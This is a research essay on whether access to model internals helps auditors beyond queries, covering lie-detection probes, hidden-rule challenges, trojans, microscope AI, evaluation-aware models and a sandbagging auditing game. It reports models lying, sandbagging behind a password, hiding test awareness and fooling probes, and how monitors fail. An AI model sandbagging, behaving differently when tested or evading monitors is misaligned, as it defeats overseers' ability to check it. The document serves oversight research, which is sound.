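| Model | Reply text, 3,000 transcripts | With word probabilities, 3,000 transcripts | With one hidden layer, 100 transcripts | With one hidden layer, 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
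| Llama 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

On average, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer were slightly better than 3,000 without any, and 3,000 with one were better still. The number of transcripts needed to make up for not having a hidden layer varied greatly between models. On Mistral, about 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities matched 100 with a hidden layer. On Gemma it took about 3,000, and on Llama and Qwen no number tested was enough. Deeper layers added 0.01 or less each on average. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the best probes.

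The published level curves are more favourable than these averages because Goyal and colleagues ran each combination 64 times, with different data splits and starting values, and plotted the best test score. An auditor could not identify the best run without knowing the answers. Plotting the best score helps text-only probes most, because their scores vary more. With 3,000 transcripts and a smaller probe, full access improved the average score on Mistral by 0.206, but the best score by only 0.187.

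Two features of the design probably make the text look less useful than it is. The 3,000 transcripts cover only about 300 statements per model, and the last thousand or so mostly repeat statements already in the sample. An auditor with that many queries could have asked about new statements instead. The text probe receives only a compressed count of the words in the question and reply, which doesn't show whether Bishkek is a city. A reader who knows some geography could catch many of these lies from the text.

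### Lies of a new kind

Goyal and colleagues then tested the trained probes on three other kinds of lies, in which the model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, picked a different answer from the one it normally gave, or misdescribed its own character. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original lies to 0.67 on the new ones. When the model picked a different answer, probes with full access were at chance on Llama (0.49) and Mistral (0.47), while those with only text and word probabilities scored 0.57 and 0.56.

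The hidden states came from runs that included the system prompt, so the probes may have partly learned to detect an instruction to lie. That would explain the high original scores and the fall, and it would mean that some of the apparent uplift came from information about the prompt that the text-only probe did not have. When the probe had access to hidden layers, training on more transcripts lowered scores on new lies by an average of 0.015 to 0.028, although scores rose for some models and kinds of lie.

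Full access still helped somewhat. Across the eight combinations of model and new lie for which Goyal and colleagues report both figures, full access averaged 0.68 and text alone averaged 0.54.

### The boost from black-box to white-box monitoring

Researchers who study lie detectors call uplift a *black-to-white performance boost*. Goyal and colleagues cite a benchmark by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which white-box deception probes weakly outperformed black-box ones. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, but those scores alone don't show a boost, because someone reading the same transcripts might also score highly.

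In a lie-detection contest in July 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, measured the white-box boost over a much stronger black-box method. In the black-box method, a separate language model first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then listed the claims in the reply and judged whether the reply was deceptive. This method averaged an AUROC of 0.926 across three model families and two datasets. The white-box version averaged 0.945, a boost of 0.019, but did worse than the black-box method in one of the six combinations of model family and dataset.

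Even this boost depended little on hidden layers. The main addition was asking the suspect model whether its reply had been honest and reading the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The rules already allowed black-box teams to ask such questions, but not to see the probabilities. EleutherAI let a probe on the activations contribute only when the transcript included tool use and no claims that the judge could check, because probes that worked on one kind of lie often failed on another. Each of the five probes it later tested gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies on at least one new dataset.

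In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026), Oldfield, Im and colleagues distinguished between kinds of white-box access. They asked models for moral judgments, with a hint about which answer the user preferred, and trained monitors to predict whether the hint had changed the answer. Some monitors read the activations from the original run, while others read activations that the same model produced from an altered transcript, such as one with the whole conversation pasted into a single message.

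Monitors given the original activations scored 0.96 to 0.98, at most 0.014 better than the best alternative. A single number, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two possible answers, scored 0.92 to 0.96 without using any hidden layers. If the model only slightly preferred the hinted answer, it would probably have chosen the other one without the hint. The gap was much less reliable when rewording the question changed whether the hint mattered, and the original activations often had a larger advantage in those cases.

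All these monitors ran on the model's own weights, so the 0.014 measures only the value of the original activations. An analyst who can send one more query could more simply ask the same question without the hint, which is how the researchers obtained the correct labels.

Even when a boost is small or negative, internals can save computation. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, compared ways of detecting harmful replies from a model with 32 billion parameters. Two language models that read the text scored 0.995 and 0.996, while four kinds of activation probe scored between 0.965 and 0.982. But the language models have four and seven billion parameters and must process the conversation separately, whereas the probes reuse activations the model has already computed. According to *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), using a probe to check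 everything and a language model to examine only some cases typically matches a language-model monitor with a half to a third of the computation.

### Analysts without labelled examples

These probes learned from examples with known answers. An analyst looking for a hidden rule has no such examples, because labelling inputs by whether they trigger the rule requires knowing the rule. The analyst could train a probe on other models with known rules, as Goyal and colleagues did for fairness gaps, but the fall from 0.99 to 0.67 suggests that such a probe might fail on a rule of a different kind. Even an accurate probe only gives each input a score, so the analyst would still have to infer the rule from the scores.

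The measured exchange rates are therefore poor estimates of the rates for hidden rules. Goyal and colleagues did not let the probes choose their queries, and they suggest that others could add adaptive querying to the grid as a resource. The small effect of probe size is also little evidence about how much searching through candidate rules would help. In Pando, a program beat GPT-5.1 by doing such a search with the same ten answers.

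The black-box judge's success in the lie-detection contest may not carry over to hidden rules either, because the judge relied on knowledge it shared with the suspect model. EleutherAI showed this with 120 trivia questions. The suspect model answered every one with "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one," though it knew half the answers. Three judges still distinguished the lies from the honest replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, apparently by considering whether they knew the answers themselves. That would not help with an arbitrary planted rule, such as a threshold on an invented laboratory value.

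The reason the three tasks differ does apply to hidden rules. A rule that affects many inputs resembles a fairness gap, since ordinary outputs contain the evidence and more queries can replace access. A rule with a rare trigger is closer to the substituted answers, because a small random sample of outputs will probably contain no sign of it, in which case no amount of computation on that sample can recover the rule.

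Level curves could show where one situation changes to the other. Pando already varies one of the quantities these curves would need, the number of answers. The same hidden layer helped as much as about 900 extra transcripts on one of Mistral and Qwen and more than 2,900 on the other, which suggests that the curves would also have to cover several models.

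## How a challenge should set its query budget and report its baselines

Several of these experiments left the value of internals unclear because of how they were designed. Pando's analysts could not choose their queries. AuditBench never combined its best black-box tools with its white-box ones, and Anthropic's auditing game had no team with access to the weights but not the training data. The organiser of a new challenge can avoid these gaps by planning the budget, the baselines and the report together.

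Two existing projects offer precedents, although neither involves finding a hidden rule. In 2026, AIcrowd ran a contest with the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on estimating the average outputs of random networks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) is a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms inside language models, and it covers four tasks and five models.

### Counting queries and computation

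For a loan model, a query is one application and the decision on it. Queries to a language model need a more careful definition, because an analyst can hold a ten-turn conversation or send 100 prompts with one call to a tool. The simplest fair rule is to count the model's replies and limit their length, since one very long reply could answer many questions. Refusals should count too, because an auditor of a real model would also have used a query on them. The organiser must also state whether analysts see decisions, scores or word probabilities, and show every group the same kind of output.

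White-box tools also run the model, often many times. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass and a backward pass, which together need about three times the arithmetic of an ordinary run. Mueller and colleagues note that activation patching takes more compute as the number of components grows, but attribution patching does not. In a model with 24 layers of 16 attention heads, patching every head for one pair of inputs takes 384 runs, plus two to record the original activations. Attribution patching takes about as much arithmetic as four runs.

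Whether these runs should count toward the query budget depends on why there is a budget. If the budget reflects how many decisions a company will let an outsider see, patching should not count, because a patched run shows what an altered model would have done. Counting one patching experiment as 386 queries would also rule the method out under a budget of 100. But if nobody counts these runs at all, the white-box analyst gets extra computation that the other analyst could have used for more queries.

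The organiser should keep two counts. The query count covers inputs on which the analyst sees the unaltered model's output, and it has a strict limit. The computation count covers all the computation the analyst uses, measured in ordinary runs of the model, and the organiser reports it. If white-box analysts typically use as much computation as 1,000 runs, the query-only analyst should also get one attempt with 1,000 queries, so that readers can compare the two when both use the same amount of computation.

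A query limit is hard to enforce once an analyst has the weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model in private as often as they like. The weights therefore have to stay inside a tool that records each use. In the stroke audits, Liu and Yang logged every call to their calculator, and a program flagged any call that tried to inspect the tool instead of querying the model. It flagged four calls, all in runs where Astra had the weights and its code tried to loop over them in a way the tool did not allow.

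AIcrowd's contest gave every method the same budget, counted in arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that entrants could use black-box methods because the aim was to find whatever works best, and that counting operations reduces the advantage of heavily optimised code. In the second phase, each network had 16 layers of 1,024 units, so one run took about $2 \times 16 \times 1{,}024^2 = 2^{25}$ operations. The budget was $2^{41}$ operations, enough for $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ runs, so entrants could work out how much plain sampling a cleverer method had to beat.

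Even this budget had gaps. In the first phase, entrants could do some computation outside the library that counted operations, and it counted against the budget according to how long it took. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announced a ban on this and any other computation the library could not track. The budget never covered lookup tables or other material that entrants had prepared in advance. A hidden-rule challenge has the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of computation to train, and with libraries of useful prompts. Leaving both out of the budget is reasonable if entrants made them before seeing the models, but the report should state what resources went into making them.

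The challenge should also limit the analysts' effort. Each group should have the same amount of time and, for AI agents, the same number of tokens, including tokens in tool output.

### Adaptive queries and a range of budgets

If every analyst gets the same fixed queries, a difference in scores must come from the tool or from how the analyst used it. Zhong and colleagues chose this design for Pando and list it as a limitation, because a real auditor decides what to ask next. The design also prevents internals from helping analysts choose good queries, which is one of the main ways they could help. The main comparison should therefore let analysts choose their queries, and a smaller one should give them random queries. If internals help only when analysts can choose, the benefit probably comes from better choices about what to ask.

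A single query budget gives the organiser too much influence over the result. In Pando, for example, relevance patching looked more than twice as useful with three answers as with ten. Running the challenge at several budgets, such as 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 queries, shows how quickly the uplift shrinks as the budget grows. MIB handles circuit size in a similar way. Larger circuits usually reproduce more of a model's behaviour, so the benchmark scores the area under a curve across many circuit sizes.

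For hidden rules, the curve is more useful than the area under it, because an auditor limited to 100 queries doesn't need an average that includes results at 1,000. If the organiser also varied the level of access, the same results would provide the level curves that Goyal and colleagues drew.

### Choosing the main budget in a pilot

One of the budgets should be the main one, set so that the query-only analyst recovers some of the rules but not all. If the baseline is 97%, internals can add at most three percentage points. If it is zero, the rules may be too hard for anyone, and comparing two analysts who both fail is uninformative.

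The organiser can find a suitable budget by running the query-only analyst on about 20 pilot rules at each candidate budget, starting from the counting bound of $\log_2 N$. With 20 rules, a recovery rate near 50% has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which is too imprecise for a final result but precise enough to detect a baseline near zero or 100%. A pilot score between 40% and 70% leaves room for uplift in the main experiment.

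The pilot should include only the query-only analyst. If the organiser also looks at white-box scores and picks the budget with the largest gap, part of that gap will be luck and will disappear in the main experiment. The main experiment should also use different rules from the pilot, because the organiser has tuned the budget to the pilot rules.

Including rules of several difficulties protects against a badly chosen query budget. In Pando, most of the useful comparisons came from trees of medium depth. If a rule has a rare trigger, the baseline may stay near zero at every practical budget. The organiser should then report the largest budget tried rather than keep raising it until the baseline succeeds.

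### The ladder of baselines

Chance is the lowest baseline, but its value isn't always obvious. In Pando, a program that always predicted the more common of the ten known answers was right on only 48.4% of the other inputs. This is probably because the 100 inputs for each model were split almost evenly between the two answers, so an answer that is over-represented among the ten is under-represented among the other 90.

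Guessing can also score well. AuditBench lets an agent name ten possible behaviours from a collection of only 14. An agent that always listed the same ten would succeed on 40 of the 56 models, or 71%, without sending a query, while the best tool reached 58%. The agent in the published experiments wasn't given the list, but AuditBench is now public, and newer models may have been trained on it. A challenge therefore needs unpublished rules and a guessing baseline that uses everything an entrant could know about how the organiser chose them. MIB keeps a private test set for a similar reason.

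Another simple baseline is to copy the answer to the most similar known input. In Pando, logistic regression did slightly worse than this, probably because the hidden rules are decision trees, which a weighted sum fits poorly. Beating a baseline that assumes the wrong kind of rule is weak evidence that a tool helps.

The next baseline is a search over the known family of rules. In Pando, this search beat GPT-5.1 when both had the same ten answers. This baseline shows how much information in the queries the analyst failed to use. A purpose-written script can go further by choosing its own queries. The one in the stroke audits did this and found all 24 planted flaws. Such a script also needs debugging. The first version of Liu and Yang's script found no planted subgroups in a test on simulated outcomes, so they improved its search before the main runs. Without that fix, Astra would have looked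 far better by comparison.

These programs are written to look for a known kind of rule, so they are not a fair baseline for an analyst who doesn't know what kind to look for. Measuring uplift requires running the same analyst with the same instructions but without internals, once with random queries and once with queries it chooses. This baseline should also get as much development as the white-box analyst. Pando did not do this when it searched through 78 versions of a white-box agent.

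The organiser will probably have to build the strong query-only baselines. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition built on MIB, in which three teams entered eight methods for locating circuits and one team entered two methods for locating variables. A challenge with so few entrants, all there to test interpretability methods, may not attract a good query-only analyst. A separate prize for query-only entries would help.

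### Sixteen saliency tools and an edge detector

A 2023 benchmark shows how much a very simple baseline can reveal. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 *trojans* in an image classifier. A trojan is a hidden rule that links a trigger to a wrong answer. One made the network answer "bullfrog" whenever a picture contained a smiley-face sticker.

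They then tested 16 *saliency* tools, which mark the parts of an image that supposedly led to the network's decision. The tools received images that already contained a sticker, so they did not have to discover the trigger. The researchers measured how closely each tool's map matched the sticker's position for 100 images and two networks. They did the same for an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness or colour and never uses the network.

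Most of the tools struggled to beat the edge detector. Only *occlusion*, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the network's output changes, did so consistently. Five others did somewhat better than the edge detector on average.

Occlusion and four of the five runners-up work by altering the image and need only queries that return a score. Ten of the 16 tools used gradients, and only one of those beat the edge detector on average. An analyst with black-box access could therefore have run nearly all the tools that worked. This is easy to miss when a benchmark groups them all as interpretability tools, so a challenge should record the access each tool needs and the number of queries it uses. For example, occlusion takes 196 queries on an image 224 pixels wide if the covered patch moves 16 pixels at a time.

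In a second test, people looked at images that other tools had generated from the network and picked the trigger from eight options. With images from the best single tool, they chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, so the images clearly contained information about the triggers. But the test had no query-only analyst, who could have pasted hundreds of ordinary objects into pictures and watched for a strange answer, so it doesn't show that the information had to come from inside the network.

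### Which group gets what

White-box analysts should keep every black-box tool, including the best prompts and scaffolding the organiser can provide. An analyst who gains a sparse autoencoder but loses a good prompting tool may do worse even if the autoencoder is useful. If the white-box score is lower even though the analyst kept every tool, that is a real finding about that analyst and the added tool.

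Training data needs its own groups because it can reveal the rule directly. The cleanest design has four groups, which receive queries alone, queries with internals, queries with data, and queries with both. Suppose they recover 40%, 50%, 80% and 82% of the rules, respectively. Internals then add ten points for an analyst without the data and two for an analyst who has it. With only the first and last groups, the organiser would see a 42-point gap and could easily credit most of it to internals. An organiser who can't run four groups should withhold both the data and the original model from everyone.

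### Controls with randomised networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain activity that appeared to track the people's emotions. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests, so some gave positive results by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar problems and recommends running each method on networks that cannot contain the mechanism it looks for.

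The test is simple. Let $T$ be the tool's score on the real network and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ its scores on $B$ networks with randomised weights. The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B+1}.$$

If the real network beats all 20 randomised networks, the p-value is $1/21 \approx 0.048$, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty controls are therefore enough for a basic test, and they require no retraining.

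The paper applies this to *probes*, simple classifiers that predict some property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether film reviews were positive much better than guessing did, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Much of the information was already in the words, and the untrained layers preserved it. Comparing the probes only with guessing would therefore have overstated how much BERT's training contributed.

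Different controls measure different things. In another experiment, probes predicted the locations of places from the activations of a small language model. As a control, the researchers kept the learned word embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the activations after the randomised layers explained about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the embeddings, so this control isolates the small contribution of those layers.

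For a planted rule, full randomisation is an easy test to pass, because it removes the model's knowledge of language along with the rule. A model trained the same way on a different rule is a stricter control. If a tool ranks income and debt highest in a model that uses them, it should not rank them highest in 20 models that use other fields.

The analyst also needs a control. In some runs, the organiser can secretly replace the tool's output with output from a model with a different rule, leaving the queries unchanged. If the analyst still scores above the query-only baseline, the output is probably helping in a general way, perhaps by prompting a more careful check of each field. A score below the baseline would mean the analyst relied on the output and was misled.

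### How many rules a challenge needs

Suppose the query-only analyst recovers 60% of rules and the white-box analyst 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, with separate rules for each group, the number of rules per group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.60 \times 0.40 + 0.75 \times 0.25]}{(0.75-0.60)^2} \approx 149.$$

The challenge needs about 150 independent rules per group, or 300 in all. With 24 rules per group, the number of planted flaws in the stroke audits, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about 20%. Detecting an uplift of five points, from 60% to 65%, would take nearly 1,500 rules per group.

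Giving both analysts the same rules reduces the number of models to train. If their successes were independent, about 155 shared rules would be enough. In practice, some rules are easy for both analysts and others are hard for both. Suppose 20% of the rules are recovered only by the white-box analyst, 5% are recovered only by the query-only analyst, and the two get the same result on the rest. Then about 85 shared rules are enough. The report should give these paired counts, because each analyst's overall success rate does not show how often their results differed.

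An AI agent can easily attempt the same rule both with and without internals, because it can start each attempt with no memory of the last. People remember the answer, so each person should work on half the rules with internals and the other half without, and a second person should do the reverse.

Running the same analyst repeatedly on one rule adds less information than testing new rules. If there are $m$ runs per rule and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs on the same rule, then $n$ runs are worth about

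$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Liu and Yang used this formula in the stroke audits, where perfect agreement between runs meant that 72 counted as 24. The 95% interval for Astra's success rate was 80% to 99%. Treating the runs as independent would have given 88% to 99%.

In the trojan survey, treating every answer as independent would greatly understate the uncertainty. For the best tool, 100 people answered questions about the same 12 trojans, giving 1,200 answers. If these were all independent, the average of 47% would have a standard error of 1.4 points. But people identified one trojan 1% of the time and another 99% of the time, and the standard error calculated from the 12 trojan averages is about 11 points. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that with only 12 trojans, their results may be sensitive to the design.

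### False alarms, refusals and equivalent queries

A challenge also needs null models. They should go through the same training as the others so that analysts cannot recognise them by side effects, and analysts should not know how many there are. If an analyst raises no false alarms on 60 null models, their true false-alarm rate is probably below 5%. If they raise none on 20, we can only conclude that the rate is probably below 14%.

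Even a fairly low false-alarm rate matters when hidden rules are rare. Suppose an analyst recovers 75% of hidden rules and raises a false alarm on 10% of models without one. If one model in 20 has a hidden rule, only about 28% of the analyst's reports will be correct.

Some analysts will give no usable answer. Liu and Yang decided in advance that an invalid reply would count as finding nothing, and AIcrowd replaced failed predictions with zeros. A hidden-rule challenge should count a refusal as a failure, so that nobody can raise a score by skipping hard cases. But it should report refusals separately from wrong answers. A high refusal rate in one group may come from a fault in the prompt that the organiser can fix, as it did when Astra declined to name a biased group of patients.

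The most practical way to express uplift may be the number of extra queries a query-only analyst would need to reach the same score. The Alignment Research Center similarly describes the value of knowing a network's structure in terms of the number of samples it saves. The organiser can read the number off the query-only curve. Suppose the baseline is 73% with 300 queries and 81% with 1,000, and the white-box analyst scores 75% with 100. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale, the query-only analyst would need about 400 queries, so the internals saved about 300. Small errors in the scores can change this figure considerably. If the query-only analyst scores 60% with 100 queries, a white-box score of 70% would correspond to about 230 queries and a score of 80% to about 860. If the white-box score is above the whole curve, the report can only state that the largest budget was not enough to match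 it.

### Fixing the rules before the runs

Before any analyst starts, the organiser should publish or lock the scoring program, the main budget, the number of rules and how refusals are treated. If a program can't check an answer, whoever scores it should not know which group it came from.

A locked plan can still be corrected if the changes come before the results and everyone can see them. Liu and Yang fixed their judging rules before they trained any stroke model, then reviewed everything again and made seven changes before the first audit. One change fixed a serious leak. When Astra's code failed, the error message would have shown the part of the program that planted the flaw. The paper also lists two departures from the plan that came after the runs.

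AIcrowd protected its ranking from tuning by rerunning each team's chosen entry on networks that nobody had seen. If two entries were too close to separate, it would generate more networks. It also cut each team's submissions from 50 to 10 a day, which made it harder to improve a score by trial and error.

The best methods in the contest's first phase tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's, which calculate from the weights, would be more competitive. This change makes sense in a contest meant to improve such methods, but it also means that a second-phase win for one of them would be weaker evidence that internals beat sampling in general. A challenge meant to measure uplift should keep its rules and models fixed, or report the results from before and after a change together.

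### A completed report

The table shows an example report for an invented challenge with 160 loan models, each with a different hidden rule, and 60 null models. A rule counts as recovered if the analyst's version predicts at least 95% of held-out decisions. Unless otherwise noted in the table, analysts choose their own queries and the budget is the main one, 100 queries.

| Measure | Queries only | Queries and internals |
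|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, random queries | 3% | – |
| Search over the rule family, random queries | 52% | – |
| Purpose-written script | 66% | – |
| Analyst, random queries | 44% | 57% |
| Analyst, 30 queries | 41% | 62% |
| Analyst, 100 queries (main result) | 60% | 75% |
| Analyst, 300 queries | 73% | 81% |
| Analyst, 1,000 queries | 81% | 84% |
| Uplift, with 95% interval | – | 15 points (8 to 22) |
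| Rules that only this analyst recovered | 8 of 160 | 32 of 160 |
| Analyst, tool output from another model | – | 59% |
| Refusals, counted as failures | 8 of 160 | 3 of 160 |
| False alarms on null models | 3 of 60 | 6 of 60 |
| Median computation, in runs of the model | 100 | 1,000 |
| Queries needed to recover 75% of rules | about 400 | 100 |

In this example, internals clearly help an analyst limited to 100 queries, and the result with another model's output suggests that the help comes from information about the right model. At equal computation, however, the query-only analyst does better, recovering 81% of the rules with 1,000 queries. The white-box analyst raised twice as many false alarms, but with only 60 null models, the difference could easily be chance.

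## What a gap between the two kinds of access would show

Suppose a real challenge found a gap like the one in the invented report, where access to internals raised recovery from 60% to 75% of rules at 100 queries. The argument from that gap to the need for a microscope has three premises. The first is that nobody needs to read the internals to recover a rule if queries can recover it with an acceptable number of attempts. The second is that recovering a rule requires internals if queries fail and access to internals works. The third is that results for planted rules carry over to the knowledge that models pick up in ordinary training, which a microscope is meant to study.

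If queries alone recover a hidden rule, then recovering it does not require access to the model's internals. This is nearly true by definition, and people who dispute it usually disagree about how much querying is acceptable or want something other than the rule. It is less certain that recovery requires internal access when queries fail, because a failure shows only that one method did not work at one query budget. A claim that internal access is required therefore holds only relative to the query methods someone has tried, unless there is a proof that no query method could work within the budget, as there is for rules that fire on a single input.

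### Today's tools and analysts

The same caution applies when internals add nothing, because a better tool may appear later, as relevance patching did in 2025. If Zhong and colleagues had run Pando without it, their best uplift on models without explanations would have been more than a third smaller.

Query methods improve along with tools for studying internals, so better tools are no reason to expect the gap to grow. If access to internals gives no measurable advantage, that result is a sound guide for someone who has to choose a method now. The result is unlikely to change if the query-only analyst already recovers nearly every rule, because future tools could add little.

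### Behaviour outside the sampled inputs

A recovered rule can predict every sampled decision and still miss a trigger. This problem underlies much of Casper and colleagues' case against relying on black-box audits. They point out that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. Auditors must guess which inputs matter, and their guesses tend to miss backdoors and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). A developer who knows the tests can also train the model to pass them without fixing the flaw.

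They argue that internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' politics. Queries only let the auditor collect conversations in which the model doesn't pander, but with access to internals the auditor can also train a classifier to tell from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier succeeds, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics.

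The reassuring result would probably be rare, though, because a language model given the prompt "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact whether or not it panders. Pando's models likewise represented a car's condition when their rules ignored it. A classifier may also fail only because it is too simple.

In a test with planted rules, the organiser can reduce the sampling problem by including held-out inputs that set off the trigger. An analyst who missed the trigger will get those inputs wrong, whichever kind of access they had. Nobody can do this for a real model with an unknown trigger, so high accuracy on ordinary inputs should not count as full recovery for such a model.

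### The case for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues give other reasons for white-box access. Gradients make it much easier to find inputs that cause failures, especially for image models. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. With black-box access, an auditor can't test a model separately from the filters on its inputs and outputs, and learns little about how to repair a fault.

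They also note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used prompts developed with white-box methods on an open model and then tried on the closed one. An apparent query-only success can therefore depend on white-box access to a similar model. A fair challenge would have to record whether query-only analysts had practised on such a model.

Some black-box attacks are competitive, particularly against language models. Black-box and white-box attacks tend to find different failures. Many black-box attacks produce readable prompts, whereas the best white-box attacks often produce strings that look like nonsense and that a person would be very unlikely to try.

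Zero uplift on one set of rules would not refute the conclusion that white-box access allows more scrutiny, because an auditor with white-box access can do everything a black-box auditor can and more. But having more techniques available doesn't show that auditors find more in practice, and in AuditBench the best tools used only queries.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, though only on the inputs the auditor sends, and this access carries fewer risks than stronger access. A rigorous audit can still need more than this minimum, so the two positions are compatible. To limit leaks from white-box access, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tools through an interface that never releases the weights, or hosting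 auditors on site, as nuclear facilities host international inspectors.

### Hubinger's proposal for microscope AI

Microscope AI was an attempt to limit what models do, but querying a model means running it, so a query-only success might not serve the proposal's purpose. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) adds a safety check to Olah's idea. Before studying what a predictive model has learned, developers use interpretability tools to check that it only models the data and does not perform *optimization*, meaning a search for whatever best achieves some goal. If they find any optimization, they halt.

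The proposal does not forbid running the model. Training runs the model on every example, and activations and gradients exist only when it processes an input. The proposal excludes models that take actions in the world, so sending queries to a predictor in a closed setting does not violate it.

But some queries are riskier than others. Hubinger notes that a model able to answer "what is the best action for this agent in this situation?" probably has to perform some optimization. A pure predictor would have to exclude such questions or estimate the answers another way. For example, asking for the best plan to increase a harvest might raise this problem, while asking how rainfall affects the harvest doesn't.

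Relying on outputs is also dangerous if the check for optimization fails and the model is deceptive, because the model could choose answers to influence the analyst. Recovering a general rule gives some protection, since other people can test the rule on fresh data, which is harder to do with a single piece of advice. Internals are not a complete safeguard either, as Hubinger doubts elsewhere in the paper that interpretability tools would withstand a model actively trying to fool them.

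Queries could therefore replace the part of the proposal that extracts knowledge, but not the check for optimization. That check concerns how the model computes its answers, and two models with the same outputs can compute them differently. The check would still be needed even if access to internals didn't help recover rules. It is unclear whether anyone can do it, because Hubinger considers it an open question whether there is a sensible way to distinguish optimization from modelling.

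The comparison is more informative about cost. Hubinger expected that developers could train powerful predictors competitively, but did not know how expensive it would be to extract what the predictors had learned. If queries extract the same knowledge more cheaply, developers under competitive pressure will probably use queries. Hubinger also asks whether better human understanding is enough to replace AI agents. It might be for a few important decisions, such as a chief executive's, but not for controlling a robot's hand or making thousands of minor choices. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* ranks microscope AI last in importance among four benefits of interpretability, and reports that Olah thought it unlikely to be competitive.

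### Models that recognise tests

A loan network treats an auditor's application like any other, but a language model can often tell when someone is testing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute asked two Anthropic models after an interaction whether it had been a test. Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without being asked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. If a hidden rule applies only when the model thinks nobody is testing it, 10,000 queries that all look like tests may reveal no more about the rule than a single query would.

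Access to internals helped in one such case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual alignment tests, but it was good at recognising tests. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

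This is a gap between the two kinds of access on a real model, although the true rate may not be 8%. Changing activations can have side effects, and some other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without changing its behaviour in the same way. The researchers also used the internals to make their queries more informative, rather than to read off a rule.

Donnelly and colleagues tested whether internals can show that a model has recognised a particular prompt as a test. They trained the 27-billion-parameter language model Qwen3.5 to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and to avoid mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. They then applied ten probes, 22 measures from a method related to the logit lens, and activation oracles, all without information about the symbol's new meaning. None of these methods reliably predicted when the symbol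 would appear.

The symbol is an imperfect label, which may explain part of the failure. It appeared in 99.7% of answers to one multiple-choice exam, but also in 14.8% of replies to ordinary users' messages. Telling the model it was being evaluated raised the symbol's rate on one set of harmful requests from 2.6% to 93.9%, so beliefs about testing do affect it. But the model may also have partly learned to mark anything that looks like an exam question.

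Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Query-only analysts can make recognition less likely by using realistic inputs, such as requests from real users, but they cannot easily confirm that the model took the inputs as real.

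### A game in which both kinds of access fell short

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a planted rule of this kind. A model sandbags when it hides how capable it is. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had distracting habits. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers, using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception.

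The second team classified only one of the five models correctly, and labeled all three honest ones as sandbaggers. This result gives no sign that the team's methods worked, but it doesn't show that they were worse than guessing, since tossing a coin for each model would do that badly or worse 19% of the time. The sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger, but also reacted to harmless habits such as double negatives.

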